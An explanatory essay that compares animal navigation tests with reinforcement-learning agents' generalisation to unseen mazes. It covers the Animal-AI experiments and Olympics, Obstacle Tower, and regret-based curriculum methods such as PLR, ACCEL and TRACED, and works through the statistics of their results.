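Many Hebb–Williams problems resemble an older and simpler test, the detour task. The experimenter puts food behind a barrier, and the animal has to go around the barrier to reach it, which may require moving away from the food at first. In the cylinder version, as Crosby and colleagues describe it, the food is inside a transparent tube whose open ends are to the animal's left and right. An animal that reaches straight for the food hits the wall of the tube.

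Experimenters often train animals on an opaque tube until they reliably go to an open end, then test them on a transparent version that was withheld during training. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues gave this test to dozens of species and found large differences in how often animals went to the opening without first bumping into the front.

Success shows that the animal is not simply moving straight towards the food and that it can resist an attractive shortcut. But this version is a weak test of navigation, because the animal learned the correct movement during training and only has to repeat it when the food is visible. A barrier in an open space is a better test, provided the animal has not practised going around that barrier. Even then, an animal that has lived behind glass may already have learned that transparent barriers can block its way.

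### No animal is without a history

Every animal in these experiments has also had earlier practice at navigation. Tolman's rats had just finished 18 days of daily trials on another maze, and the paper calls them "maze-wise". If practice on mazes is a confound, the best-known shortcut experiment in psychology has it too. A wild rat would have the same problem, since it has spent its life finding its way through burrows.

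Harry Harlow's experiments with rhesus monkeys, published in 1949, make the objection much harder to answer. Harlow showed each monkey two objects, one with food under it, and kept the food under the same object for several trials. Then he began a new problem with two new objects. A monkey can only guess on the first trial of a problem, but the result shows which object it should choose from then on. At first the monkeys learned each problem slowly. After more than 300 problems, they chose correctly on the second trial with new objects well over 90 per cent of the time.

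Harlow called this a learning set, or learning to learn. The monkeys had no stored answer to a new problem, so the skill they had gained from practice was a general one. Their long practice is no reason to dismiss their success, because it produced that skill. If practice can create a skill, a test on untrained animals may miss what the species is able to learn. Harlow did not use mazes, but the same reasoning applies to maze tests.

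Given this objection, the first-presentation rule has to be weaker. Every animal has some experience, so the rule can require only that the animal has not practised on the type of apparatus in the test, and that the researcher reports what the animal has done before. Beyret and colleagues list an animal's evolutionary history, development, previous training and familiarity with the apparatus among the things a researcher must consider when interpreting a result.

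Researchers can also compare animals with different prior experience. *The Symmetrical Maze* (Davenport, Hagquist and Rankin, 1970) describes such a comparison among three groups of rats. The maze, an automated relative of the Hebb–Williams maze, has four practice problems and 12 test problems, arranged so that solving one would help as little as possible with the next. Ten rats had grown up in the laboratory and had already done several learning tasks in other apparatus. Another ten had also grown up there and been handled often, but had done no such tasks. The third group was 30 rats that the researchers had bought as adults and hardly handled.

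The experienced rats made 270 errors on average, the bought rats 351, and the rats that had been handled but never trained 251. Without this last group, the difference between the other two could have been mistaken for an effect of practice. Handling, or something else about growing up in the laboratory, seems to have mattered more than experience of learning tasks. The bought rats did worse mainly in the first half of the series, and the differences were minor on the last six problems. They may have been nervous at first, in which case their early errors reflected a missing basic ability and had little to do with finding a route.

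The other common response is to test one skill with several apparatuses. Crosby and colleagues recommend setups that need the same skill but differ in their stimuli or required movements, because a trained sequence that works in one is unlikely to work in all. Researchers now combine such tasks into small test batteries. An animal that does well in a radial maze, on a detour task and in a rearranged box is less likely to be relying on a single habit.

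This works only if the apparatuses cannot all be solved with the same trick. Davenport and colleagues correlated rats' errors across the standard Hebb–Williams problems. Among the first 11 problems, all 55 pairwise correlations were positive, and 46 were above 0.41. The problems seemed to measure much the same thing, and the researchers noticed that most of them involved a detour. A rat that was good at detours would therefore do well on nearly all of them, and its scores on the 11 problems would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 11.

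## What happened when one agent had trained on the tested kind of maze and another had not?

Animals always bring some earlier experience to a maze, but designers can decide everything an artificial agent meets before the test. Beyret and colleagues did this in a small experiment that accompanied their 2019 proposal. They trained one agent on 2×2 room mazes and another on arenas with scattered walls, then tested both on four types of maze. The agent trained on 2×2 mazes almost never failed in them, but it reached the food in fewer than half of the circular mazes. The agent that had never seen a maze did much worse on 2×2 mazes and about as badly as the first agent on circular ones.

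### Training with and without mazes

Both agents saw the standard Animal-AI arena through a camera and were trained with PPO using identical settings. Each agent's network had a single hidden layer of 256 units and no recurrent memory, so the agent could not remember which openings it had already tried. During training, each agent received a small curiosity bonus, a reward for reaching situations it had failed to predict.

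The 2×2 agent trained on randomised versions of one type of maze. The other agent followed a curriculum, a sequence of arenas that became harder as it improved. In level 1, the agent started at one end of the arena with food near the other end and a single wall, nine units long, somewhere between them. It had 250 steps to reach the food. Level 3 had three such walls, one behind another, and a limit of 400 steps. By level 13 there were 14 walls, half of them at right angles to the rest, the food could be anywhere, and the limit was 500 steps. The walls never crossed, because Animal-AI does not place objects where they would overlap. If it cannot place an object in 20 tries, it leaves the object out, so a crowded arena might have had fewer than 14 walls.

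The agent moved up a level after succeeding in 510 of 600 episodes (85 per cent). Nothing in the curriculum looked like a room with a doorway. The curriculum gave the agent the ability to move, a reason to look for food and some experience of getting around obstacles, which is roughly what an animal brings to a first-presentation test.

Beyret and colleagues trained four agents of each kind, each with a different random seed, until the scores levelled off. For the test, they chose the best 2×2 agent overall and the curriculum agent that did best on the hardest level.

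The four test types were 2×2 mazes, 3×3 mazes, "scrambled" mazes and circular mazes, in order of decreasing similarity to the 2×2 agent's training. Neither agent learned anything during the test. A rat can be new to an apparatus only once, but an agent with a fixed network and no memory meets every test maze as if for the first time. These were the results:

| Agent and measure | 2×2 | 3×3 | Scrambled | Circular |
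|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 agent, success rate | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |
| Curriculum agent, success rate | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |
| 2×2 agent, average reward | 1.82 | 1.18 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Curriculum agent, average reward | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The food had a diameter of 2, so rewards could range from −1 to just under 2.

### A smaller drop from a lower start

Beyret and colleagues reported that the 2×2 agent did much worse as the mazes became less like its training mazes. Its success rate fell by 58 percentage points from 2×2 to circular mazes, while the curriculum agent's fell by only 25. The curriculum agent did worse than the 2×2 agent on 2×2 mazes but almost matched it on circular ones.

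It's tempting to conclude that training without mazes gave the curriculum agent a more general skill. The scores do not support this. The difference between the two drops is 58 − 25 = 33 points, and the same figures can be arranged another way:

(99 − 41) − (64 − 39) = (99 − 64) − (41 − 39) = 35 − 2 = 33.

The curriculum agent's smaller drop therefore comes almost entirely from its lower score on 2×2 mazes, the only type the other agent had trained on. Like the generalisation gap, a smaller drop means little when the agents start from different scores.

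A fairer comparison uses the three maze types that neither agent had trained on. The 2×2 agent scored higher on all three, averaging 58 per cent against the curriculum agent's 54. An animal researcher might count the 2×2 agent's training as a confound on the 3×3 mazes, since these are arguably just larger versions of 2×2 mazes. The 2×2 agent also led by two points on each of the other two types, so it carried over at least as much of what it had learned as the curriculum agent did.

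The average rewards also contain some information about speed. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share s of episodes and uses, on average, a share τ of the available time when it succeeds. Each success earns 2 − τ on average and each failure earns −1, so the average reward is

A = s(2 − τ) − (1 − s), which gives τ = 3 − (A + 1)/s.

In successful episodes on circular mazes, the 2×2 agent used about 27 per cent of the available time and the curriculum agent about 36 per cent. On 2×2 mazes, the figures were 15 and 34 per cent. So the 2×2 agent was also faster, even where the success rates were nearly equal. The comparison is rough, because the agents may have succeeded in different mazes, and the slower one may have solved some harder ones.

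*Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) compares agents that each trained in a single grid-world environment. Those trained in four rooms joined by openings went on to solve a high percentage of the whole set of environments, while those trained in an empty 5×5 room solved 33 per cent. The four rooms may simply be good practice, since an agent trained on only one type of maze can still learn to look for gaps in walls and go through them, which is useful in many other environments.

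### Newer or just harder?

All four types of maze were new to the curriculum agent, yet its success rate ranged from 39 to 70 per cent. It also did better on 3×3 mazes than on 2×2 mazes. Practice cannot explain these differences, so some types must have been harder for the agent than others, either in themselves or because they looked less like arenas with scattered walls.

The 2×2 agent's fall from 99 to 41 per cent is hard to interpret because circular mazes were new to it and probably also harder. Separating the two effects would require testing an agent with the same network that had trained on circular mazes. If that agent scored 95 per cent, the 2×2 agent's 41 per cent would mostly reflect a failure to transfer. If it scored 45 per cent, the lack of training on circular mazes would explain very little of the fall, and the network would be the likely cause. For example, an agent without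 memory can return to the same dead end repeatedly, whatever it trained on.

The paper also gives no chance baseline. If random movement succeeded in 35 per cent of circular mazes, neither agent had carried over much skill, but if it succeeded in 5 per cent, both had carried over a good deal.

In their later work on Animal-AI, Voudouris and colleagues provide a simple way to measure this. Their random agent picks one of the nine actions with equal probability, repeats it for about five steps and then picks again. Running it through the four types of maze would have taken little effort and made all eight success rates easier to interpret.

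### Two percentage points

Beyret and colleagues do not report how many test episodes lie behind each success rate, which matters most for the narrow differences. If two agents have success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured over n independent episodes, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is approximately

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n].

For 41 and 39 per cent, this is 14 points with 100 episodes per agent and 4 points with 1,000. The table gives the 2×2 agent's lead on every type, with the margin for both assumed numbers of episodes:

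| Maze type | Lead of the 2×2 agent | Margin with 100 episodes | Margin with 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 35 points | ±10 | ±3 |
| 3×3 | 8 points | ±12 | ±4 |
| Scrambled | 2 points | ±14 | ±4 |
| Circular | 2 points | ±14 | ±4 |

The lead on 2×2 mazes is real whether each agent ran 100 episodes or 1,000. The lead on 3×3 mazes would be convincing with 1,000 episodes but not with 100. On scrambled and circular mazes, the agents could be equally good, or the curriculum agent could be slightly better. Distinguishing 41 per cent from 39 would take about 4,600 episodes per agent. "Near parity" is a reasonable description of the circular result, but with 100 episodes the data would also fit a lead of 16 points for the 2×2 agent or 12 for the curriculum agent.

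The curriculum agent's score was 6 points higher on 3×3 mazes than on 2×2 mazes, but this comparison has the same problem. The difference is within the 13-point margin for 100 episodes and outside the 4-point margin for 1,000. The agent's score fell 31 points from 3×3 to circular mazes, well outside either margin, which supports the conclusion that the maze types differed in difficulty for this agent even if the 6-point difference is due to chance.

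These margins account for luck in the test episodes but not in training, and each row of results comes from a single agent, picked as the best of four. The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so a typical agent of either kind may well have been worse. The two selection rules also differed. The curriculum agent was the best of its four on the hardest arenas of scattered walls, but another might have been better in mazes. The published scores therefore show how these two agents performed much more clearly than what the two training sets usually produce.

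The experiment shows that an agent can solve 99 per cent of mazes of the type it trained on and still fail most mazes of another type. A test on the training type alone would not have revealed this. The experiment only illustrates how one might find out whether training without mazes leads to a more transferable skill. The curriculum agent did not outscore the other agent on any type of maze, so its results are not evidence that it had more of that skill.

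Beyret and colleagues presented the results as giving "an idea" of how researchers could use the environment. They added that more varied training would require larger sets of tests for valid conclusions. Citing the experiment as proof that a curriculum generalises better goes beyond what they claimed.

### Algorithm and training set together

Letting designers choose their own training mazes also makes it harder to compare algorithms. Beyret and colleagues gave a hypothetical example in which one team trains an agent with PPO on curriculum A, and another team uses Rainbow, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, on curriculum B. If the PPO agent scores higher on the same test, that does not show that PPO is the better algorithm, because the score depends on both the algorithm and the curriculum, and curriculum A may have prepared its agent better.

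In the paper's own experiment, both agents used the same algorithm and settings, so any difference between them must come from what they trained on, leaving aside luck in training. But one training set contained rooms and the other scattered walls, and only the second rose in difficulty. Testing whether the rising difficulty mattered would also require training an agent on level 13 from the start, or training one on 2×2 mazes that gradually became harder.

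A comparison that uses only one algorithm also can't show whether another would give the same result. Voudouris and colleagues found a case in which two algorithms gave different results. Their agent had to press a button to release food and then collect it. They trained agents with PPO and Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its environment, for two million steps each. Some agents trained only on the final task. Others began right in front of the button, where they were likely to press it by accident, and started further away as training went on.

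Over 100 test episodes, Dreamer-v3 did significantly better with the curriculum than without it. PPO solved some configurations with the curriculum and never learned to press the button without it, but neither PPO agent did significantly better than the random agent. A researcher who had used only PPO could have concluded that the curriculum made little difference. The test used the final training task rather than a new one, but the same thing could happen with held-out mazes.

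A more informative design combines every algorithm with every way of training. Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova (2024) did this in *AMaze* with PPO and A2C, another common algorithm. Their agents follow signs through a maze, and some of the signs are misleading. One group trained directly on a hard maze, and another worked up to the same maze in ten stages. For a third group, a person watched the agents and chose their next mazes. The staged and interactive methods both generalised better than direct training, with median gains of 50 to 100 per cent depending on the algorithm, the method and the measure. Because both algorithms were trained in all three ways, a reader can separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the training mazes.

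Many researchers who study curricula take the less demanding approach of using the same algorithm for every agent. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), for example, every agent gets 20,000 rounds of PPO updates before being tested on the held-out mazes, so that the comparison is between curricula. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same with ten hand-made test mazes. Its new method had an average solve rate of 98 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for two older methods. Such a result shows only that one curriculum is better than another for PPO agents of that design.

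### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 2019 maze experiment. Voudouris and colleagues rebuilt the environment and ran new agents in it, but did not repeat the comparison between the 2×2 agent and the curriculum agent. Researchers have studied a similar question in several other experiments.

Jeewa, Pillay and Jembere (2020), in *Learning to Generalise in Sparse Reward Navigation Environments*, also used PPO for every agent. One agent followed a curriculum that started in small arenas with at most one obstacle, moved on to mazes, and then repeated this sequence in progressively larger arenas. A second agent trained in full-size mazes from the start and earned a curiosity bonus. A third had both the curriculum and the bonus. For each agent, the researchers picked the best of five training runs and tested it for 1,000 episodes on each group of unseen mazes.

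All three agents did about equally well in the standard mazes. The curriculum agent did best in the difficult ones and was the only one to solve a spiral maze, but it failed in most of its attempts at difficult mazes that were rotated versions of its training mazes. This is better evidence for a curriculum than the 2019 experiment provides. But all three agents had practised in mazes, so this comparison does not test whether an agent needs such practice. The groups of completely new mazes also contained only three mazes each. A thousand episodes can measure an agent's success in those three mazes very precisely but provide little evidence about its success in others.

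The fullest version of the 2019 design comes from Gleason and Jenkin (2022), in *Nonholonomic Robot Navigation of Mazes using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated robot that steers like a car and cannot reverse. It senses the distance to obstacles in nine directions and, unlike the Animal-AI agents, always knows where the goal is. They used four types of maze. A labyrinth has a single path without branches, and a perfect maze has branches and dead ends but no loops. A braid maze has loops but no dead ends, and a partial-braid maze has both. One agent trained on each type, and each agent then made 100 attempts at every type, with this many successes:

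| Test mazes | Labyrinth agent | Braid agent | Partial-braid agent | Perfect-maze agent | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 94 | 96 | 83 | 68 | – |
| Braid | 34 | 64 | 80 | 78 | – |
| Partial braid | 23 | 35 | 64 | 62 | 37 |
| Perfect | 20 | 32 | 49 | 51 | 22 |

Gleason and Jenkin left out the random score for labyrinths and braid mazes because these mazes have no dead ends, so their random searcher cannot get stuck and will always reach the goal eventually.

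Each row of this table includes an agent that trained on the tested type of maze, so the results indicate how hard each type was. The 2019 experiment had such an agent only for 2×2 mazes. The agent trained on perfect mazes succeeded in only 51 of them, so another agent's 49 is close to the best that any of these agents achieved. Without the 51 for comparison, a reader might mistake 49 for a serious failure to transfer.

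The table also shows that training on the tested type of maze is not always the best preparation. In braid mazes, the agents trained on partial-braid and perfect mazes succeeded 80 and 78 times, while the agent trained on braid mazes succeeded 64 times. Both differences are just large enough that luck in the test episodes probably doesn't explain them, although, as in 2019, only one agent was trained on each type. Gleason and Jenkin suggest that the braid agent learned to steer well but not to find its way, because it never met a dead end in training.

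The braid agent's score in partial-braid mazes supports this explanation. It succeeded in 35 of 100, while random moves succeeded in 37, so its score was no better than chance and does not show partial transfer. The random searcher had an advantage because it moved from square to square and did not have to steer, so the braid agent may have had some skill that this comparison doesn't show. Nobody knows whether the success rates of 41 and 39 per cent in the circular mazes of 2019 were also no better than chance.

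## What happened when the whole set of tests was kept secret?

In the 2019 maze experiment, the same researchers chose both the training arenas and the test mazes. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition held the same year, the organisers wrote 900 tests and kept them secret, while 60 teams spent four months training agents in whatever arenas they liked. The best scores on the hidden tests were almost nine in ten for the simplest mazes, about half for radial mazes and less than a third for detours.

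### What the teams knew

The test set, called the Animal-AI Testbed, contains 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions. Crosby and colleagues based most of the tasks on animal experiments. The tasks cover navigation and other skills, such as counting and tool use. Each test has a time limit and a pass mark, which an agent can usually reach only by collecting all the available food.

The teams had the simulator and could build any configuration for training. To evaluate an agent, a team sent it to a private server, which returned only the number of tests passed. According to *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020), an announcement by GoodAI, a sponsor, the teams also knew the names and brief descriptions of the ten groups of tests and saw a separate score for each.

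Secrecy made it very unlikely that an agent had trained on the test configurations, but it could still have practised on the same types of maze. A team that knew the tests came from animal research could read about the radial maze, which has arms running out from a central hub, and build one for practice. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) explain in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* that teams did not have to submit details of their training. As a result, nobody can say which types of maze were held out for most agents.

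### How far an agent gets by heading for food

Crosby and colleagues compared the entrants with a simple hand-coded agent that has no memory and doesn't plan. It adds up the colours in the left and right halves of its view, then steers towards food and away from harmful objects. The table gives its pass rate in three categories of navigation test, along with the mean and best pass rates of the entrants that beat it over the whole Testbed.

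| Category | Tests | Hand-coded baseline | Mean entrant | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-mazes | 69 | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Detours | 45 | 0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7.4% | 30.5% | 51.9% |

In a Y-maze, the agent can see what is in both arms before it chooses one. The baseline passed 50 of the 69 tests just by steering towards food. A high score therefore mainly shows that an agent recognises food and prefers the better option. Animal researchers commonly use Y-mazes to study the same abilities.

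The hand-coded baseline failed all 45 detour tests, in which a barrier blocks the direct route to the food. Passing a detour test does not necessarily show planning, because an agent that bumps into the barrier and then moves randomly may sometimes get around it. Testing a random agent would have shown how often this happens, but the hand-coded agent is the only baseline in the published competition results.

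In a typical radial maze, the agent must collect the food from every arm before time runs out, so returning to an empty arm can make it fail. The baseline passed 4 of the 54 tests, and the best entrant passed 28. The best entrant may have done better because it remembered the places it had visited, or because it followed a habit such as always entering the next arm to the right.

To allow for what the baseline achieves, take its pass rate b and an entrant's pass rate s, and calculate how much of the remaining range the entrant covered:

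(s − b)/(100 − b).

The mean entrant's figure is 14 per cent in Y-mazes, 18 per cent in detours and 25 per cent in radial mazes. This makes Y-mazes the entrants' worst category of the three, when before they were the best. The calculation is rough because it assumes that entrants pass every test the baseline passes.

### Training without seeing the tests

Denys Makoviichuk built the winning agent, Trrrrr, using PPO and a network with memory. Makoviichuk designed arenas by hand, with some features randomised, and trained the agent in them. Makoviichuk then watched how it behaved on a home-made test set and adjusted the arenas, the algorithm or the rewards to correct its weaknesses.

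One adjustment was a small reward for moving upwards, which made the agent seek out ramps. This helps when a ramp leads to food, but it may also have distracted the agent. Voudouris and colleagues later saw it circling on a large ramp instead of looking for hidden food. The agent also failed two ramp tasks that the runner-up, ironbar, solved, and ironbar's listed methods don't mention this reward.

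Many agents had a gap in their training that their teams had apparently not noticed. In the tests on support and gravity, food may fall or rest on top of another object. The hand-coded baseline passed 40.7 per cent of these tests, but the entrants that beat it overall averaged 30.6 per cent. Crosby and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour and found that many did not recognise food in the upper half of their view. These agents had presumably trained mostly with food on the ground.

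A test drawn from the same distribution as the training arenas would probably have missed the problem. If the teams had seen the hidden tests, they could have added raised food to the training arenas, and the gap would never have shown up in the scores. The failure also makes the category harder to interpret, because an agent that does not recognise food above it will fail whether or not it can predict where falling food will land.

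### Children in the same arenas

Low scores could also mean that the tests were unreasonably hard or the controls too awkward. To check this, Voudouris and colleagues turned 40 of the tests, four from each of the ten groups, into an online game. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 finished all 40. The researchers excluded children and agents that failed more than two of the four easiest tests, which left 52 children and 30 agents.

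On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the agents 34 per cent. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in an open arena and choosing between visible options, but the children did far better when walls and other fixed obstacles were in the way. A randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child on the obstacle tests only about 3 per cent of the time.

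Even the two best agents drove into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food behind it. Trrrrr could get around a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside it, but not when the agent started inside and the food was beyond the point. An agent with a general skill at detours should manage both, although starting inside may be harder because the agent must first move away from the food. Both agents did, however, pass the radial mazes with four and six arms, while the average child scored close to the pass mark.

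At least six children passed each of the 40 tests, so none was impossible with these controls. The size of the children's lead is less certain because they had twice as much time as the agents, could repeat the tutorial as often as they liked, and played at home, where someone might have helped them. Their results seemed to depend more on experience with video games than on age, so practice mattered for them too.

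### Training on the tests themselves

After the competition, the organisers published the Testbed, which let researchers train agents on it. In a study revised in 2025, Voudouris and colleagues trained one agent with PPO and another with Dreamer-v3, using one version of each of the 300 tasks. They then tested both agents on all 900 versions. The agents had therefore already trained on a third of the test, and the rest differed only slightly from what they had trained on.

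The Dreamer-v3 agent would still have placed only 25th in the competition. The PPO agent would have placed 61st of 64, just below an agent that moves at random. A new hand-coded agent would have placed 27th without training.

The researchers also compared each agent's odds of passing a test, meaning the ratio of passes to failures, with those of the random agent. The odds were about 6.5 times as high for Dreamer-v3, 22 times for Trrrrr and ironbar, and 47 times for children. If the random agent passed 5 per cent of a set of tests, the others would pass about 25, 54 and 71 per cent. PPO did not differ significantly from the random agent.

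The agents also differed in other ways, so these results do not show that practising on the tests is useless. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps, compared with 25 million for each of the later agents. The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, since ironbar came second in the competition after 20 million. But Trrrrr and ironbar both used customised versions of PPO, received sharper images and followed their own training curricula. They were also the two most successful of about 60 entries, while the later study did not select its agents from a large field.

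The later curriculum may also have given the agents too little practice on the hardest tasks. It began with the easiest group of tests and added another group every two million steps. The hardest group appeared only in the last seven million steps, when the agents were cycling through all 300 tasks. If every episode lasted 500 steps, this would allow

7,000,000/(300 × 500) ≈ 47 attempts

at each of the hardest tasks. An agent that never reached the food in those attempts would have had little to learn from. Voudouris and colleagues expect that more training and better curricula could raise the scores.

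To measure how much exposure to Testbed tasks helps an agent, a researcher could train two copies for the same number of steps, with curricula that differ only in whether they include those tasks. It would also be useful to compare one agent's scores on the 300 versions it practised with its scores on the 600 it did not. The ranking in the 2025 study combines these two sets of scores.

### How a secret test set wears out

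Publishing the Testbed made it useful to more researchers, but its tests were no longer secret. Crosby and colleagues planned a new hidden set with unseen variations. Anyone who uses the public tests now has to establish what an agent has already seen. This includes the language models tested in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024).

Repeated submissions can weaken a secret test set well before publication. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of an agent, each with a true pass rate of 40 per cent. On 300 tests, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of

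√(0.4 × 0.6/300) ≈ 2.8 percentage points.

The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The team's best version would therefore seem to pass about 47 per cent of the tests, even though it was no better than the others. Real versions of an agent resemble one another, so the effect would usually be smaller. But a team can also use the scores to decide what to change and gradually fit the agent to tests it has never seen.

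The Obstacle Tower Challenge was a contest in which agents climbed a computer-generated tower. In a forum thread, *Multiple dead submissions*, a participant pointed out that submitting the same agent often enough should eventually produce a lucky score. The organisers had originally allowed five submissions a day to limit overfitting to the test towers, but they later raised the limit to 20 because participants needed more attempts to fix bugs.

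A separate final test gives better protection. OpenAI's *Retro Contest results* describes a contest on the video game *Sonic* in which teams made about 20 submissions each and received scores and videos of their agents on five test levels. Because this feedback could easily lead to overfitting, the organisers tested the top ten entries on 11 new levels. The ranking changed only a little and the leader stayed first, so repeated feedback had not badly distorted the order of these entries, though it could still have inflated their scores on the original levels.

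The Animal-AI Olympics had less separation between its two stages. According to GoodAI, teams could test their agents on 300 problems during the competition, and the final evaluation used 900. The 900 seem to have been the same 300 tasks with minor variations. These variations would reveal whether an agent depended on an exact starting position, but not necessarily whether its team had adjusted it to suit those tasks.

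### The test that Obstacle Tower dropped

*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) proposed two tests of generalisation. In the weak test, agents train on 100 towers and then face five new ones from the same generator. In the strong test, which is a held-out-type test, the new towers also have a visual theme the agents have never seen, with different textures, shapes and lighting.

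The researchers trained agents with PPO and Rainbow on 100 towers. Rainbow did better, completing an average of 3.4 floors in the weak test and 0.8 in the strong one, which used an unfamiliar theme. People who had practised for five minutes also did worse in the strong test, but they still completed an average of 9.3 floors, compared with 15.6 in the weak test.

Unity, the company that ran the contest, used only the weak test because its baseline agents had performed "catastrophically" on the strong one. This was practical, because a test that every entrant fails cannot rank them. Unity still thought strong tests could be a better measure of progress in AI.

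The baseline agents' results poorly predicted how well the entrants could do. The winner, Alex Nichol, trained an agent to imitate human players, then improved it with a variant of PPO. The agent completed an average of 19.4 floors in the five new towers, about as many as experienced human players. Because the contest did not include the strong test, it could not show whether the agent would have done nearly as well in a tower that looked different.

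The Animal-AI organisers kept tests that almost every agent failed. The best entrant passed only 9.5 per cent of the tool-use tests. These tests did little to rank the teams, but they showed how much the agents still could not do. Unity could have done the same by running the strong test on the leading entries without counting it towards the prizes.

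## Can training be designed so that agents solve kinds of maze they never met?

Training can be designed to do this to some extent. In one recent experiment, a program chose small mazes of scattered walls to suit each agent's weaknesses, and the agents then solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 93 per cent of attempts. However, they solved only 27 per cent of much larger mazes without loops, all of which a simple wall-follower could solve in the time allowed.

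In unsupervised environment design, a program called the teacher chooses the training mazes and keeps revising its choice as the agent improves. In the experiments described so far, people chose the mazes or wrote the rules for choosing them.

### Choosing mazes by regret

A useful training maze is one in which the agent could do better than it does. A low return is a poor sign of this, because the maze may have no route to the goal. Most teachers therefore look for high regret, which is the best achievable return minus the agent's return:

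Regret(π, θ) = U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ).

Here θ is a particular maze, π is the agent's policy, π\* is the best possible policy for that maze, and U is the average return.

Most of this research uses MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent sees a patch of 5×5 cells in front of it, and can turn left, turn right or move forward. If it reaches the goal after T steps, it earns 1 − T/250, and if it has not arrived after 250 steps, it earns nothing. Suppose the teacher is considering three mazes:

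| Maze | Best return | Agent's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the best route takes 10 steps, and the agent always arrives in 15 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Hard: the best route takes 25 steps, and the agent arrives half the time, in 100 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Impossible: walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The teacher picks the hard maze.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) explains why regret is appealing in theory. It treats training as a game in which the teacher looks for the maze with the highest regret and the agent tries to make that highest regret as low as possible. If they reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy, and no failure earns more than a success, then the agent must be able to solve every solvable maze that the teacher can build. Real training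 may never reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee does not cover mazes that the teacher cannot build.

The teacher also has to estimate regret, because the best achievable return is usually unknown. One common estimate takes the highest return the agent has earned in the maze and subtracts the return its network predicts, averaged over the episode. If the agent's best run in the hard maze took 50 steps, its highest return is 0.80. With an average prediction of 0.30, the estimated regret is 0.50, a little below the true value. But if the agent has never solved a maze, its highest return is zero, and the teacher cannot distinguish a very hard maze from an impossible one.

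The other common estimate, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent did better than its network predicted, counting cases where it did worse as zero. Mead and colleagues point out that this seems a strange way to find mazes where the agent does badly, although it has worked well in practice.

### From two agents to edited mazes

Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced unsupervised environment design in 2020 with a method called PAIRED, in which a teacher trained by reinforcement learning builds mazes. Two agents attempt each maze, and the teacher's reward is the difference between their returns, used as an estimate of regret. The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) shows a weakness of this method. In a car-racing version, the teacher often exploited differences between the two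 drivers by producing simple tracks that happened to suit one of them.

Prioritised level replay (PLR), published in 2021, does not use a trained teacher. A generator produces levels at random, and the program stores those with high scores and replays them often. Jiang tested it on ProcGen, where it significantly reduced the generalisation gap in 7 of the 16 games. A later version, robust PLR, lets the agent learn only from replayed levels and uses the agent's first attempt at a new level only to estimate regret.

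ACCEL, from 2022, adds editing. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) built on it in *TRACED*, and one round of training in their maze experiments works as follows:

1. With probability 0.2, the program draws a random maze, runs the agent in it without any learning, estimates the regret and stores the maze. The store holds up to 4,000 mazes.
2. Otherwise, it picks four stored mazes, favouring those with high priority, and trains the agent on them with PPO.
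3. After this training, it estimates their regret again.
4. It makes a few small changes to these mazes, such as adding or removing a wall, runs the agent in the edited versions and stores them.

A simple maze can become a difficult one over many rounds of editing.

TRACED keeps this loop but changes how mazes are ranked. To positive value loss it adds the error of a second network, which predicts what the agent will see next. A maze can then rank highly because the agent's surroundings are hard to predict, even if the agent rarely does better than expected. TRACED also gives extra priority to a maze if the estimated regret of other mazes fell after the agent practised on it. The prediction error seems to matter more than this extra priority. When Cho and colleagues removed the prediction error, average success on the test mazes fell from 70 to 40 per cent, while removing the extra priority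 reduced it only to 65 per cent.

### Results on twelve test mazes

Cho and colleagues trained agents on 15×15 grids with up to 60 randomly placed walls, then tested them zero-shot on 12 kinds of maze from earlier research. Some are fixed designs, such as Sixteen Rooms and Labyrinth, and others come from a separate generator. For comparison, they trained other agents by domain randomisation, which here means drawing every training maze at random. The table gives average success rates for ten agents per method, each with a different random seed, after 10,000 PPO updates unless otherwise noted.

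| Test | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | ACCEL | TRACED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 10% | 50% | 60% | 93% |
| Sixteen Rooms | 40% | 81% | 76% | 53% |
| Four Rooms | 32% | 47% | 46% | 46% |
| Loop-free, medium | 6% | 24% | 41% | 64% |
| Average of all 12 | 23% | 45% | 54% | 66% |
| Average of all 12 after 20,000 updates | 41% | 65% | 60% | – |
| Loop-free, 51×51 | 0% | 2% | 9% | 27% |
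| Loop-free, 100×100 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% |

The choice of training mazes matters. Every agent used PPO, yet average success after 10,000 updates ranged from 23 to 66 per cent. Extra computing time does not explain TRACED's lead over domain randomisation. The TRACED agents took 13.8 hours to train, while domain randomisation reached only 41 per cent after 12.4 hours and twice as many updates.

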